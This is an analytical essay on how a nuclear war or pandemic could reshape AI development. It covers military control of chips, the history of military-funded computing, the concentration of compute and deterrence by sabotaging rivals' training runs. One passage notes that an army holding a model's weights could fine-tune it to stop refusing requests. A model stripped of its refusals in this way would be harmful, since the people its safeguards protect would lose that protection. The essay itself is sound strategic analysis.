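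### What armed forces would have after a catastrophe

Fuel may be the military's most useful asset. The American armed forces burn roughly 12 billion litres a year in peacetime. A training run on 10,000 chips would need about 120,000 litres of diesel a day, less than half of 1% of the forces' average daily use. Military transport aircraft could also bring in chips, spare parts and staff.

Protected sites would help less. The Cheyenne Mountain complex in Colorado, built under several hundred metres of granite to survive a nuclear attack, has diesel generators of about 10 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, they could power about 5,000 H100s if nothing else in the mountain needed electricity. An army could keep model weights and enough chips to run many copies at such sites, but it would have to do most large training runs above ground.

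Emergency law would widen the armed forces' powers. American law normally keeps soldiers out of policing, but the Insurrection Act allows exceptions. The Communications Act lets the president take over communications networks in wartime. The army governed Hawaii under martial law from December 1941 to October 1944 and tried civilians in military courts. The Supreme Court did not rule those trials unlawful until 1946. Governments' plans for moving their leaders to safety and transmitting orders also rely heavily on military aircraft and radio networks.

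Armed forces are vulnerable to both disasters, however. Their bases would be among the first targets in a nuclear war, and disease spreads quickly in their crowded quarters. In 2020, COVID-19 infected about a quarter of the crew of the aircraft carrier USS Theodore Roosevelt and kept the ship out of action for nearly two months.

### Who built the first computers

In *Military Roots* (1988), a chapter of his history of the computer, Kenneth Flamm traces how American and British military needs produced the first electronic computers. The table also covers chips.

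| Project | Who paid | Who directed and built it | When civilian firms took over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus, 1943 | British government | Government codebreakers and Post Office engineers | Never |
| ENIAC, 1943–1945 | US Army | University of Pennsylvania | From 1946, when its designers left to found a company |
| SAGE air defence, 1950s | US Air Force | MIT, IBM and a spin-off from RAND | Early 1960s, when IBM applied its experience to airline bookings |
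| Transistor, from 1947 | AT&T, then partly the US military | AT&T's Bell Labs | In private hands from the start |
| Integrated circuit, from 1958 | Mostly Texas Instruments, which hoped for military orders | Texas Instruments and other firms | Private buyers were the majority by 1969 |

Colossus helped the codebreakers at Bletchley Park read messages between German army commanders. The first machine had about 1,500 electronic valves, and ten copies of a larger version were working by the end of the war. Colossus came two years before ENIAC and used comparable technology, but Britain kept the details secret until the mid-1970s. By most accounts, the Bank of England refused Colossus's chief engineer, Tommy Flowers, a loan to build a similar machine because it doubted that one could work, and he was not allowed to tell the bank that he had already built several.

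ENIAC was meant to calculate firing tables for artillery. The army ignored the first proposal for it in August 1942. A laboratory at the National Cash Register company was working on a calculator for the army until late that year, when the navy took over the laboratory for codebreaking despite the army's protests. Flamm infers from the dates that losing this laboratory helped persuade the army to pay for ENIAC in 1943. After a catastrophe, branches of the same armed forces might likewise fight over one surviving data centre.

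The army also took a risk on ENIAC that leading scientists opposed. The machine had almost 18,000 valves, and the government's wartime research office thought electronic parts were too unreliable for calculation. ENIAC cost nearly $800,000 and was ready for testing in November 1945, after the war had ended.

After the war, the navy offered its codebreaking engineers permanent government jobs, and they refused. It asked National Cash Register to carry on the work, but the company wanted to return to its profitable office machines. Seventeen companies and various individuals declined to invest in a new firm. Eventually a backer with navy connections helped some of the engineers start Engineering Research Associates, and the navy bent its contracting rules to give the firm work. By one estimate, the firm accounted for 80% of the value of computers sold in the United States up to 1952. The firm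 built only one unit of its first commercial model, which came with no documentation or operating system.

The SAGE network tracked Soviet bombers by radar and computer. It grew out of Whirlwind, an MIT machine that the navy had ordered for a flight simulator. Whirlwind became so expensive that MIT's funding request for one year equalled about 80% of the navy research office's budget for mathematics. The air force rescued the project after the first Soviet atomic test and the start of the Korean War. IBM built more than fifty large computers for SAGE and had 7,000 to 8,000 people working on the network at the peak. Air force contracts provided over half of IBM's revenue from electronic computers in the 1950s.

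AT&T invented the transistor with its own money. Its managers worried that the military would classify the device, so they showed it to officers privately in 1948. The officers did not ask for secrecy. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Defense Department funded about 25% of Bell Labs' transistor research in the 1950s. The department also paid for trial production lines at five companies.

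### How the government's share fell

The table combines two sets of figures. Flamm's *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research* estimates how much of computer makers' research and development the government funded. Mowery's *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (2011) gives the government's share of integrated circuit purchases. Both sets cover the whole federal government, including NASA, so the military's share was lower.

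| Period | Government share of computer makers' research | Government share of integrated circuit sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | About 60% | None sold yet |
| 1962 | No figure | 100% |
| Mid-1960s | About a third | 55% (1965) |
| Mid-1970s | 22% (1975) | 20% (1974) |
| About 1980 | 13% (1980) | 10% (1978) |
| 1997 | 0.4% | No figure |

The government's share of chip sales fell because civilian demand grew, even though the government was buying far more. Multiplying its share by total sales gives about $4 million of purchases in 1962, $150 million in 1969 and $210 million in 1978, before adjusting for inflation. Over the same period, civilian purchases rose from zero to nearly $1.9 billion. Military orders helped start this growth because each doubling of the number of chips ever made cut production costs by 20–30%, and cheaper chips attracted private customers.

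The armed forces then lost most of their influence over the technology. By the 1970s, military chips often performed worse than commercial ones, though they withstood heat and vibration better. In 1980 the Defense Department began a programme to close the gap, budgeted at slightly more than $200 million over six years. As Mowery recounts, it lasted ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives.

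Computing took about thirty years to shift from relying mainly on the military to relying mainly on the commercial market. Business use overtook military use by the mid-1960s, but Flamm thinks the commercial market became the main force behind new computer technology only in the mid-1970s. The shift was faster for chips, which went from having no private buyers to selling mostly to private buyers in seven years or less.

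### Whether civilians would regain control

All of this happened in the world's richest economy, which had grown during the war. The navy's engineers could refuse government posts because they expected to find other work, and National Cash Register could refuse navy contracts because shops and offices wanted its machines. After a nuclear war, an engineer might depend on army rations, and a company might have no customer but the military. Civilian control might then not return, even if the generals did not want to keep power.

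The Soviet Union shows what can happen without a large civilian market. Its engineers built good early computers, mostly for the military and scientific institutes. But few Soviet organisations could choose and buy machines as American businesses did, and in the late 1960s the government decided to base its main computer range on copies of IBM's. Central planning and limits on trade also held Soviet computing back, so the missing market can't explain everything.

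AI would probably also improve more slowly without private buyers. If the American government had remained the only customer for integrated circuits, and total production had reached only a fifth of its actual level, chips would have cost about twice as much, assuming that each doubling of total production cut costs by 25%. In a country where the army was the only buyer of AI, developers would earn less revenue and get fewer ideas from users. Companies in Japan or Europe could eventually overtake them if they still had private customers.

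The return to commercial work may also be quicker than in the 1940s, because AI companies already have commercial products, whereas ENIAC's designers had to persuade people that businesses would want a computer. If customers came back within a year or two, as they might after a pandemic that left the power grid working, the companies could resume their old business much as National Cash Register did.

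Secrecy could still prevent this. The American military wanted many companies and universities to understand computers, so it circulated designs widely. Army lawyers ruled that the main ideas behind ENIAC's successor were in the public domain because a report on them had already circulated. But a government that saw its best AI model as a decisive weapon would probably keep it secret, as Britain did with Colossus.

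### Military dependence on companies in 2026

The American military has a much smaller role in funding AI than it had in early computing. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The combined maximum of $800 million is about what Anthropic alone now spends on compute and infrastructure in a week.

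The military also rents much of its computing. In 2022 the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. These are four of the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips. The Pentagon's own AI portal, GenAI.mil, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). Its models come from Google, OpenAI and xAI.

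The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance showed how hard it can be to change suppliers. The Pentagon had insisted on using the company's models for "all lawful purposes". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that about 90% of the military's classified AI work had moved to other companies' models by September. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted it had been a mistake to be "solely reliant on one model" and said users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. But in late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

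American courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. In August a judge in San Francisco struck down one of its two designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for its views. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority was concerned that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an important operation fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The Pentagon has also asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates" (Biddle, *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026).

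A company's power to limit how an army uses its AI model depends on courts, contracts and control of the model. An army that had the model's weights, enough chips and a few competent engineers could fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. After a collapse, it would have little reason to negotiate with the company.

China's policy of military-civil fusion aims to avoid disputes like this by making private companies and universities share technology with the armed forces. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in the mid-2010s, and a Chinese company would find it very hard to refuse the army in public. The Chinese military also uses civilian models. In 2024, researchers linked to its Academy of Military Science described a military chatbot they had built on Meta's Llama. In the NATO–Russia case, China's armed forces could keep relying on intact companies, so they would not need to run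 AI development themselves.

### Using AI and advancing it

No armed force is known to have trained a frontier model. The failed chip programme of the 1980s suggests that a military can't catch up with a fast-moving commercial industry through spending alone. Militaries can also find it difficult to use AI well. One American official told Vincent that he or she could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems, which didn't allow the official to build AI agents or connect the model to email. This is one person's impression, but it points to a problem with military computer systems that a better model would not solve.

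Much of this argument depends on commercial developers continuing to improve their models. If they had all stopped, an army could lead even if it made slow progress. It would not need to know how to build AI. The US Army lacked the expertise to design ENIAC in 1943, so it paid a university to do so. After a nuclear war, an army could offer researchers food, electricity and safety in return for developing AI.

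The navy's wartime laboratory suggests that engineers can be inventive even under direct military control. It grew from 20 people to 1,100 and built about 1,200 codebreaking machines of roughly 140 types. But its engineers had an urgent goal and a steady supply of parts, and they expected to go home when the war ended.

An army would therefore have a fair chance of advancing AI if it kept a research team together and let the researchers choose their own methods. It would do much worse with only a seized data centre and its own technicians, who could run and adapt existing models but would struggle to train better ones. In a pandemic, most of the researchers and their employers would survive, so the army would do better to guard the data centres, deliver fuel and leave the research to the companies.

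## Whether one power or many would lead

An army or a company could control all AI development in its own country and still have equally capable rivals abroad. In a unipolar outcome, one actor would lead by so much that no rival could restrain it. In a fragmented outcome, several actors would develop advanced AI separately, and none could control the others. A nuclear war could lead to fragmentation first and a unipolar outcome later, because the country with the most surviving chips might not be the one that gets newly made chips.

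### What makes a lead decisive

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls much the same thing a strategic monopoly. A country with the best model gains this advantage only if, before its rivals catch up, it turns the model's work into weapons, goods or political control that they can't resist.

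AI that does AI research could make a small lead much larger. Suppose two developers each double their research speed whenever they complete a stage that would take a year at today's speed, and one is a stage ahead of its rival. The rival needs 12 months to finish the stage the leader has already finished, and the leader finishes three more in the first ten and a half months. But a rival that keeps all its resources still reaches every stage 12 months after the leader, so the leader has only a year to use its advantage.

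A catastrophe could stretch that year into several. Tadepalli's formula suggests that heavy losses of chips and researchers would slow a rival to a quarter of its old speed, so its next stage would take four years. If the leader suffered the same losses, it would have more time but far fewer chips and researchers. No developer could keep doubling its speed for long without more chips.

Nuclear weapons might still keep the leader from gaining a decisive advantage. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the winner of an AI race would not rule the world as long as its rivals could answer an attack with nuclear weapons. AI might help find missile submarines or disrupt launch orders, but they doubt this would be easy, since the ocean hides submarines well and the weapons are old, simple and not connected to networks. The leader might win wars in other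 countries and push its rivals out of distant regions, but still not dare to invade the rivals themselves. Power would then be very unequal, but the world would not be unipolar.

A large war would weaken this protection, because the survivors would have fired many of their weapons and lost others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize, V, that would make a nuclear first strike worthwhile:

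V = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π

Here π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike, which is small enough to ignore. If full retaliation would do 100 units of damage and the strike has a 10% chance of working, the prize has to be worth at least 900 to justify the strike. If an earlier war has raised that chance to 80% and cut the possible damage to 20, a prize worth 5 is enough. The numbers are invented, but the temptation to strike grows very fast as the enemy's arsenal shrinks. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that an AI leader would dominate completely and that its rivals would have no second strike. These assumptions fit a wrecked rival much better than an intact one.

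### A spared China and the United States in 1945

The NATO–Russia case comes closest to giving one country a decisive lead, because China would keep its factories and researchers while its rivals struggled to rebuild. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* considers how uneven growth could let one country conquer the rest. Industrialisation took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi suggests a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to 95%. A long stagnation among its rivals could have the same effect.

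The war itself would take China only a small part of the way to producing 95% of world output. NATO members and Russia produce roughly half of the world's output, and China about a sixth. If the war destroyed 90% of NATO and Russian production and none elsewhere, China's share would rise to slightly under a third. Its share of manufacturing would rise from 28% to about 40%. To then reach 95% of world output while other economies stayed the same size, China's economy would have to grow by 30% a year for about 14 years.

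The United States had at least as large a lead in 1945. It produced perhaps a third of the world's output and about half of its manufactured goods, its main rivals were in ruins, and it alone had the atomic bomb. Yet it did not dominate the Soviet Union. The United States had only 13 bombs in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and it cut its armed forces from 12 million people to under 2 million. In 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet government rejected. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, before the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

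The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people in the war, but in August 1949 it tested a bomb that closely followed an American design its spies had obtained. American intelligence had thought mid-1953 was the most likely date. So a spared power can have a huge economic lead and a new weapon and still fail to dominate a ruined rival, because it has too few of the weapons, doesn't want another war or can't keep its secrets.

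China's lead in AI might last longer than the American monopoly on the bomb did. The Soviet Union could mine uranium and build reactors with its own industry, whereas a ruined United States would need chipmaking machines from ASML, a company that might no longer exist. The bomb also did little to help American scientists invent the next weapon, while a better AI model could speed up work on its successor. And the Americans chose not to use their monopoly to force the Soviet Union to disarm, a choice another government might not make. But a spy can copy model weights in hours, which could end China's lead sooner.

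### Why several powers might remain

If trade broke down, even the leading country might not advance far enough to dominate anyone. Without foreign machines and materials, TSMC's fabs would eventually stop, and the leader would have only the largest share of a shrinking stock of chips. Its rivals could run open-weight models nearly as good as the best ones from before the war, and any secret weights that leaked during the collapse would narrow the gap further.

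The fighting might also continue after a nuclear exchange. Armies are spread out, so many units would survive, and the exchange might not settle the dispute that caused it. A government still at war would give its fuel and engineers to its forces first. It would also have a strong reason to attack enemy data centres, so the two sides might keep each other from leading.

Small nuclear powers could hold out against a much richer leader. Assadi thinks a nuclear-armed coalition with 5% of world output might have considerable leverage over one with 95%, citing North Korea, whose influence is out of proportion to its economy. Goldstein and Salib add that a weak state could hide a stockpile somewhere remote and threaten to cause a nuclear winter by detonating it. That threat is less convincing, because the soot that causes a nuclear winter would come mainly from burning cities.

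### What followed the collapse of empires

The western Roman Empire is the best-known case of lasting fragmentation. After the last western emperor fell in 476, kings and local lords divided its territory. The historian Walter Scheidel estimates that Rome had ruled at least 80% of Europe's people and that no later power ruled more than about 20%. The new kingdoms could not raise enough tax to pay for an army like Rome's. If the United States broke up, its regional governments might also be unable to pay for frontier AI, even if they had some of the chips and researchers.

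China also broke up several times but reunited. The Han dynasty fell in 220, and apart from a short reunion after 280, China stayed divided until 589. After the Qing dynasty fell in 1912, warlords divided much of the country within a few years, and the Communists had reunited nearly all of the mainland by 1950. Foreign weapons and advisers helped decide who won. After a nuclear war, a country that still exported chips could have a similar influence by choosing its customers.

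Two exhausted empires can also lose to an outsider. Byzantium and Persia fought from 602 to 628. Within about 25 years, Arab armies had taken Syria and Egypt from Byzantium and conquered Persia. Assadi uses the rise of Islam to warn against considering only existing powers, since someone in the year 600 who asked which state would rule the Middle East would have thought of Byzantium and Persia. The warning applies well to the US and China, because the eventual leader could be a country with hardly any AI industry today or a state that doesn't exist yet.

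These cases are only loose guides to timing. Even the quickest reunification took decades, while AI developers now measure their leads in months. But a new empire would still have to feed its soldiers and hold its territory, and AI might speed up that work much less than it speeds up research.

### How concentrated the surviving compute would be

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each competitor's share and adding the squares. A monopoly scores 1, and ten equal competitors score 0.1. The table applies this index to AI compute, with the present world total set at 100 units. It treats Europe as one actor and divides the 12 units outside the United States, China and Europe equally among four countries.

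The percentages in brackets are the assumed shares of each actor's chips that would still work in the first year, allowing for both destruction and blackouts. They illustrate the method and are not forecasts of the damage.

| | Now | NATO–Russia case | US–China case | Pandemic case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 7.2 (10%) | 3.6 (5%) | 50.4 (70%) |
| China | 10 | 10 (100%) | 0.5 (5%) | 8.5 (85%) |
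| Europe | 6 | 0.6 (10%) | 4.8 (80%) | 4.5 (75%) |
| Each of four others | 3 | 2.7 (90%) | 2.4 (80%) | 2.25 (75%) |
| World total | 100 | 28.6 | 18.5 | 72.4 |
| Largest holder | United States, 72% | China, 35% | Europe, 26% | United States, 70% |
| Concentration index | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.51 |

In the NATO–Russia case, China would replace the United States as the leader, and concentration would fall by more than half. Only 10% of American chips would still work, and the United States would need 14% to match China. China would have no more chips than before, and its share of a much smaller total would be less than the American share is now. If 30% of American chips still worked, the United States would lead with half of the total, and the concentration index would be 0.32.

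Europe's lead in the US–China case depends on European governments pooling their chips. If they didn't, the United States would still have more working compute than any other single country, even with only 5% of its chips. The estimate of Europe's starting share may also be too high. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana that serves Anthropic.

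The results change a lot once somebody makes new chips. Suppose that in the NATO–Russia case China gets a fifth of what the world bought last year, mostly from Taiwan, as well as the output of its own factories. That is 14.4 units a year. If nobody else gets any new chips, after three years China has 74% of the world's working compute and the index is 0.56, slightly higher than before the war. If the Americans and Europeans have restored power to half of their original chips by then, the index is 0.39.

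In the US–China case, if only South Korea resumes production and keeps all three units it makes each year, it has 41% of the total after three years, assuming it is one of the four smaller countries in the table. The index then rises from 0.17 to 0.24. In the pandemic case, the index returns to 0.54 if the operators come back to work and the fabs sell to the same customers as before.

These figures treat each country as a single actor, which is questionable for the United States today. If the five American companies that own 71% of the world's compute held equal shares, they would contribute only 0.10 to an index that counted companies separately. A government that pooled their chips could therefore make AI far more concentrated without getting any chips from abroad.

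### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a way for rival states to stop one another from gaining a decisive lead. Under mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence would sabotage the rival's project, and the expectation of sabotage would discourage every state from seeking such a lead. The sabotage might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs. If those failed, the state could attack power supplies and eventually data centres. To keep this from turning into a general war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build large data centres away from cities and allow inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into lasting dominance.

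If a war wrecked one party, the threat would no longer be mutual. In the NATO–Russia case, the United States would have no large AI project left for China to threaten, so it would have less reason to refrain from sabotaging China's. It might still have missile submarines and skilled hackers to do so. China could threaten the food and power that surviving Americans needed, or try to destroy the remaining American forces before they acted.

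The wrecked country would also find it hard to know when to sabotage a rival. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that even intact states can't easily observe each other's progress, and a country at war would probably lose many of its satellites, spies and analysts. The biggest sites would still be easy to find. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that just over 60 very large data centres, some unfinished, have computing capacity equal to about 27% of the world's installed AI compute. But a cluster of 10,000 chips, enough for a large training run, draws no more power than an ordinary factory, so the wrecked country might never notice it.

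*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it. Leaders who had accepted its rules might die in the war, and their successors might not know the rules existed. *Against racing to AGI* also argues that any such deterrence would be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would make dangerous projects easier. If chip production stopped, only better algorithms would have this effect, so an arrangement that somehow survived the war might last longer than it would have in peacetime.

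In the US–China case, neither country would have much left to sabotage. Some of the countries with chips, such as Japan and South Korea, have no nuclear weapons to back up a threat. A pandemic would leave the weapons and data centres in place, so MAIM could continue, but with more risk of mistakes. If a data centre lost power because its operators were ill, its owner might blame a rival. An owner might also mistake sabotage for a breakdown.

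### The first years and the long recovery

In the first few years after a nuclear war, AI development looks more likely to be split among several powers than dominated by one. The leading country would have far less working compute than the United States has now, its government would have more urgent problems than AI, and its rivals would probably still have some nuclear weapons.

Those weapons would slowly become less dangerous without maintenance. Missile submarines usually have to return for food after about three months. Modern warheads also use tritium, a radioactive gas that decays by about 5.5% a year. The United States produces its supply in two power reactors in Tennessee. If it could no longer produce tritium and refill its warheads, its arsenal would probably become unreliable within about a decade. Other countries' arsenals need similar maintenance.

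The distribution of compute would increasingly depend on who received new chips. Without a catastrophe, the shares of compute that Europe 2031 assumes for 2031 would give a concentration index of about 0.5, close to today's. After a US–China war, South Korea's output of three units a year might grow. If it grew at the recent worldwide rate of about 2.5-fold a year, which is very optimistic for the aftermath of such a war, and South Korea kept all of it, the country would have about two thirds of the world's working compute after three years.

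South Korea would more likely sell most of its chips to get food and fuel. If output stayed at three units a year and South Korea shared it equally with Europe and the other three countries, the index would still be 0.17 after three years. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy give another reason to expect the chips to spread. In their model of data centre costs, how quickly a site starts operating matters more than the price of electricity, and a one-year delay would drop the United States from first to fifth in their ranking, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. The model describes a peacetime economy, but buyers would also look for places with spare power after a war, and several countries would have some.

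In the NATO–Russia case, China would have good reason to keep the chips it got from Taiwan. Its best chance of a decisive advantage would come when it had most of the world's compute and the American arsenal had become unreliable. These might not happen at the same time, because Taiwan's fabs would start to lose machines within a few years if ASML was gone, while American warheads might remain a threat for ten years. To dominate the world rather than just lead it, China would probably have to learn to make advanced chips without Western suppliers before Taiwan's machines wore out.

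## Whether survivors would take more care over AI safety

A country or company that led AI after a catastrophe could cause another one by building a system it couldn't control. AI safety is the work of preventing this, and includes testing models for dangerous behaviour, training them to accept correction and holding back the ones that fail. A catastrophe could affect how much of this work the leader did in two ways. One is selection, since some societies would survive better than others and might value safety more or less than today's leaders do. Living through the catastrophe could also make survivors more or less careful. Selection could favour careful societies while the experience made them less careful, so the evidence on each needs separate treatment.

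### The case for expecting less care

Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, makes an early version of the pessimistic argument in *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013). He expects catastrophes to make AI more dangerous mainly by making war more likely. He argues that war speeds up technology, makes governments accept more risk to be first, and leaves them too hostile to cooperate. His main evidence is the atomic bomb. The American project began during the Second World War and needed more than 130,000 people, and he links the Indian, Pakistani and Israeli programmes to conflicts with neighbours. He also thinks that frightened or hungry people have less energy to care about others.

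These cases support the link between war and racing, but a country can only race if it has the means. After a US–China war, both sides might be unable to train a new model for years. Tomasik's argument is strongest where at least two hostile powers keep or regain their chips and electricity.

Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, worries more about who would be in charge. He thinks a catastrophe could weaken open societies relative to authoritarian ones. Advanced AI might then come from "less capable and thoughtful scientists" working for an authoritarian regime in a violent world, which he thinks would make an AI disaster considerably more likely. He admits that nobody knows why science, democracy and tolerance have advanced so far in the last few centuries, so he thinks we can't be confident that they would survive a shock much larger than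 any since they began. By his figures, the World Wars and the 1918 influenza each killed at most about 5% of humanity.

MacAskill similarly expects people to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open to new moral ideas after a catastrophe. He also thinks the world is more democratic now than it would be in most reruns of history, so a society rebuilt from scratch would probably be less democratic.

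Beckstead's argument depends on open societies being better at AI safety. The Chernobyl disaster gives some reason to think they are. In 1983 Soviet engineers noticed that lowering the control rods into one type of reactor could briefly raise its power. The authorities never properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, where this flaw contributed to the explosion in 1986. That kind of failure is less likely where engineers can publish what they find and journalists can report it. But openness does more to expose risks than to stop people from taking them. American AI companies race each other in an open society, while the Chinese government already makes developers register their models and could halt a project without going to court.

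### Which societies would be left

In the forum post *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a reply to Beckstead and MacAskill, OscarD (2026) argues that democracies would probably survive better than other countries in a nuclear winter that left fewer than a billion people alive. OscarD lists Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and possibly South Africa, all democratic, as the places that would be least damaged. OscarD got this list partly by asking language models, but published work on crops and island resilience mostly agrees with it.

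The list is less reassuring for AI, because these countries would lead it only if soot had ruined nearly everyone else. A NATO–Russia war with little soot would instead leave China ahead, as Shulman argued. After a US–China war, most of the remaining AI industry would be in the democracies of Europe, Japan and South Korea. Beckstead's fear that open societies would lose ground is therefore well founded for such a NATO–Russia war but probably wrong for a US–China war.

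OscarD also argues, partly on economic grounds, that democracy would come back where it had been lost. Inclusive institutions, which give many people a say and let them keep what they earn, seem to help long-run growth, so the community that eventually rebuilt industry would probably have them. Tomasik cites the same theory, from Acemoglu and Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*, but he also quotes its qualification that extractive institutions, which serve a small elite, can produce growth too while an economy is far from the technological frontier. This weakens OscarD's argument, because survivors rebuilding power stations and chip factories from old manuals would be far from that frontier, and a dictatorship could do well for decades before its institutions held it back.

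The other reason is historical. OscarD had an AI model list 74 major civilisations and found about four places where democracy seems to have arisen independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois and Tlaxcala in Mexico. If each new state had a 4 in 74 chance, at least one of 36 isolated states would develop some democracy with a probability of

1 − (70/74)^36 ≈ 86%

OscarD calls this evidence weak, and a single democracy among 36 states would be unlikely to lead AI development. Memory of democracy is a better reason for optimism, since people in Australia would still know what an election was after fifty years without one.

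Within each country, some people would also be more likely to survive than others. Ruthless people might do best in the first weeks by looting, but over several years OscarD expects communities that share food and keep order to outlast those that don't, so the survivors could be more cooperative than average.

In a comment on OscarD's post, David Denkenberger, who researches how to feed people after global catastrophes, points out that eventual recovery might come too late. A damaged world could fall more easily to a global totalitarian government that made itself permanent. Or values could be worse for only a short time, but people might build advanced AI during that time and lock those values into it.

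Denkenberger's objection is more serious the sooner someone could build such an AI. OscarD is thinking of recovery over decades or centuries. If a war destroyed nearly all the chips and factories, values would have about as long to recover as industry, so OscarD's optimism fits the worst catastrophes better. But a country with 10,000 working chips and a power station could train a large model in under a year, long before it had repaired its courts or held an election. The objection is therefore most serious for milder catastrophes, which leave a lot of AI equipment intact.

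### How war changes cooperation

Economic research on whether war makes people less cooperative is more encouraging than MacAskill's prediction. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from 16 studies of people exposed to war, including villagers in Burundi, former child soldiers in Uganda and schoolchildren in Georgia. People who had suffered more violence joined more local groups and behaved more generously in experiments with real money than similar people who had suffered less. Across all measures of cooperation, the average effect was 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th to the 53rd percentile. The effect showed no sign of fading over the following decade.

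The generosity went mostly to people's own group. In experiments that matched players with someone from their own village, class or ethnic group, exposure to war raised cooperation by about 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person to the 60th percentile. The effect on cooperation with outsiders was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. In Sierra Leone, young street footballers who had seen more violence gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents, and also got more yellow and red cards.

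Some later studies are less encouraging. Kibris, Pickard and Uler, in *The impact of exposure to armed conflict on altruistic and parochial preferences*, found that exposure made people give less to outsiders, mainly because of traumatic experiences. *Does War Foster Cooperation or Parochialism?* found little extra cooperation among Turkish conscripts, but more hostility to minorities and more opposition to settling conflicts peacefully. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, tested helpfulness in Northern Ireland by dropping stamped letters in the street and asking people to donate to schools. They found that conflict made Catholics and Protestants less helpful to each other and no more helpful to their own side.

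The evidence on trust is also discouraging. Bauer and colleagues found that war had an average effect on trust close to zero, while FREE Policy Briefs (2025) reports that most studies find a negative effect. In Tajikistan, where neighbours had fought each other, people who had suffered more violence trusted others in their own village less. A pandemic might do similar damage, because any stranger could be infectious. Arnstein Aassve and colleagues found lower trust among Americans whose families had emigrated after living through the 1918 influenza in badly hit countries.

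For AI safety, the difference between how people cooperate with insiders and with outsiders probably matters more than their average level of cooperation. A national project might benefit from staff who work well together and follow rules. But an agreement to slow down or share test results would have to include rivals, and the studies give little reason to think that war makes people more willing to cooperate with them. Most people favour their compatriots even without a war. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* reports this pattern in an experiment with more than 18,000 people, and suggests that it makes global problems harder to solve.

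These studies are also hard to apply to a global catastrophe. They compare people within a society that has been through a war, so they can't measure what the war did to everyone in it. In Bellows and Miguel's survey of Sierra Leone, 44% of people had lost a member of their household. If the war had made victims and non-victims alike more suspicious, comparing them would not show it.

### How war changes attitudes to risk

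Safety also depends on how willing people are to take risks. The best-known evidence that war makes people take more risks comes from Burundi. *Violent conflict and behavior* (Voors, Nillesen and colleagues, 2012) reports experiments run in 2009 with about 300 heads of household in 35 rural communities, some of which had lost up to 15% of their people. Participants chose between guaranteed sums and gambles. People from harder-hit communities gambled more when they stood to gain, but not when they stood to lose. If the relationship is linear, a community that lost 10% of its people would score 0.5 to 0.8 points higher on a 0-to-3 scale of risk-taking than one that lost none.

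They were also more generous to their neighbours and less patient. The impatience may be worse for AI safety than the gambling, because testing a model takes time now and brings benefits later, if at all. However, the finding on patience was the weakest of the three, and *Identifying the Impact of Exposure to Armed Conflict on Individual Preferences* (Kıbrıs, Cesur and colleagues, 2025) found that exposure to another conflict made people more patient, as well as more tolerant of risk.

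A study in Afghanistan suggests that violence can make people more cautious, though the finding is disputed. Callen, Isaqzadeh and colleagues (2014), in *Violence and Risk Preference*, combined a survey of 1,127 civilians with military records of nearby attacks. They asked some participants, chosen at random, to recall a frightening experience before choosing between gambles. Living near an attack made little difference by itself, but among people who had been exposed to violence, recalling fear strengthened the preference for a guaranteed reward over an uncertain one. Vieider (2018), in a comment on the paper, disputes this. He designed questions to distinguish a preference for certainty from random answers, and the results fitted random answers better.

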